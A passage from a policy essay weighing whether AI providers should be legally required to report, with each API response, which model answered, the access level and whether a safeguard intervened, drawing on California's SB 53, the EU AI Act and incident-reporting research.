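| AI Act, high-risk logging | Yes | Event logs, from December 2027 | Not required |
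| California's SB 53 | Yes | Not required | Not required |

### Should the fields be mandatory?

Mandatory reporting has prominent supporters, but the proposals here would not require API fields. In SB 53, the California Legislature declares that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is necessary because not all developers report enough voluntarily. Ezell and colleagues make a similar point about public incident databases, which usually lack sensitive details such as an agent's reasoning because contributors choose what to submit.

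Timing strengthens the case for a legal duty. Some evidence exists only while an agent is running, so an investigator can't get it afterwards unless someone recorded it. Customers can't log which classifier acted unless the provider reports it, and those with small contracts have little power to insist.

One argument against mandatory fields is that lawmakers could write the wrong definitions into law. Capability classes are a good example, since providers' thresholds differ and keep changing, and common documentation such as NIST's AI 300-1 is still in draft. Pustozerova and colleagues support broader incident reports but leave open which items should be compulsory, and they warn that the administrative burden could itself cause failures.

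A legal duty can also produce labels that are filled in but wrong, as many of the P3P privacy codes were. Penalties for false statements would help. SB 53 already forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that knowingly returned a false safeguard status could arguably break this rule, although the law doesn't require developers to provide the status.

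Security is the other main objection. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who deliberately causes an incident so that the resulting report will reveal a company's secrets. They also note that concerns about exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting under the Biological Weapons Convention. Their counterexample is European aviation, which requires reports but removes identifying details and protects those who report from punishment. Providers could similarly share the details of a safeguard event only with the customer concerned and investigators.

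These objections are much stronger against ratings than against facts about a single answer. Experts can disagree about whether a model is "High" in cybersecurity, but it is a matter of fact which model replied, which access level applied and whether a safeguard withheld or redirected the response. The provider's systems already have to handle this information. A legal duty limited to those three facts would cover most of what an incident investigator needs from the provider, without requiring agreement on a scale of danger.

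The EU might be able to start with existing law, because Article 53 lets the Commission amend Annex XII as technology develops. The Commission could add a requirement to describe a model's safeguards and the response fields that report them. But the annex covers documentation about a model, so requiring providers to return facts with every answer would probably need new legislation.
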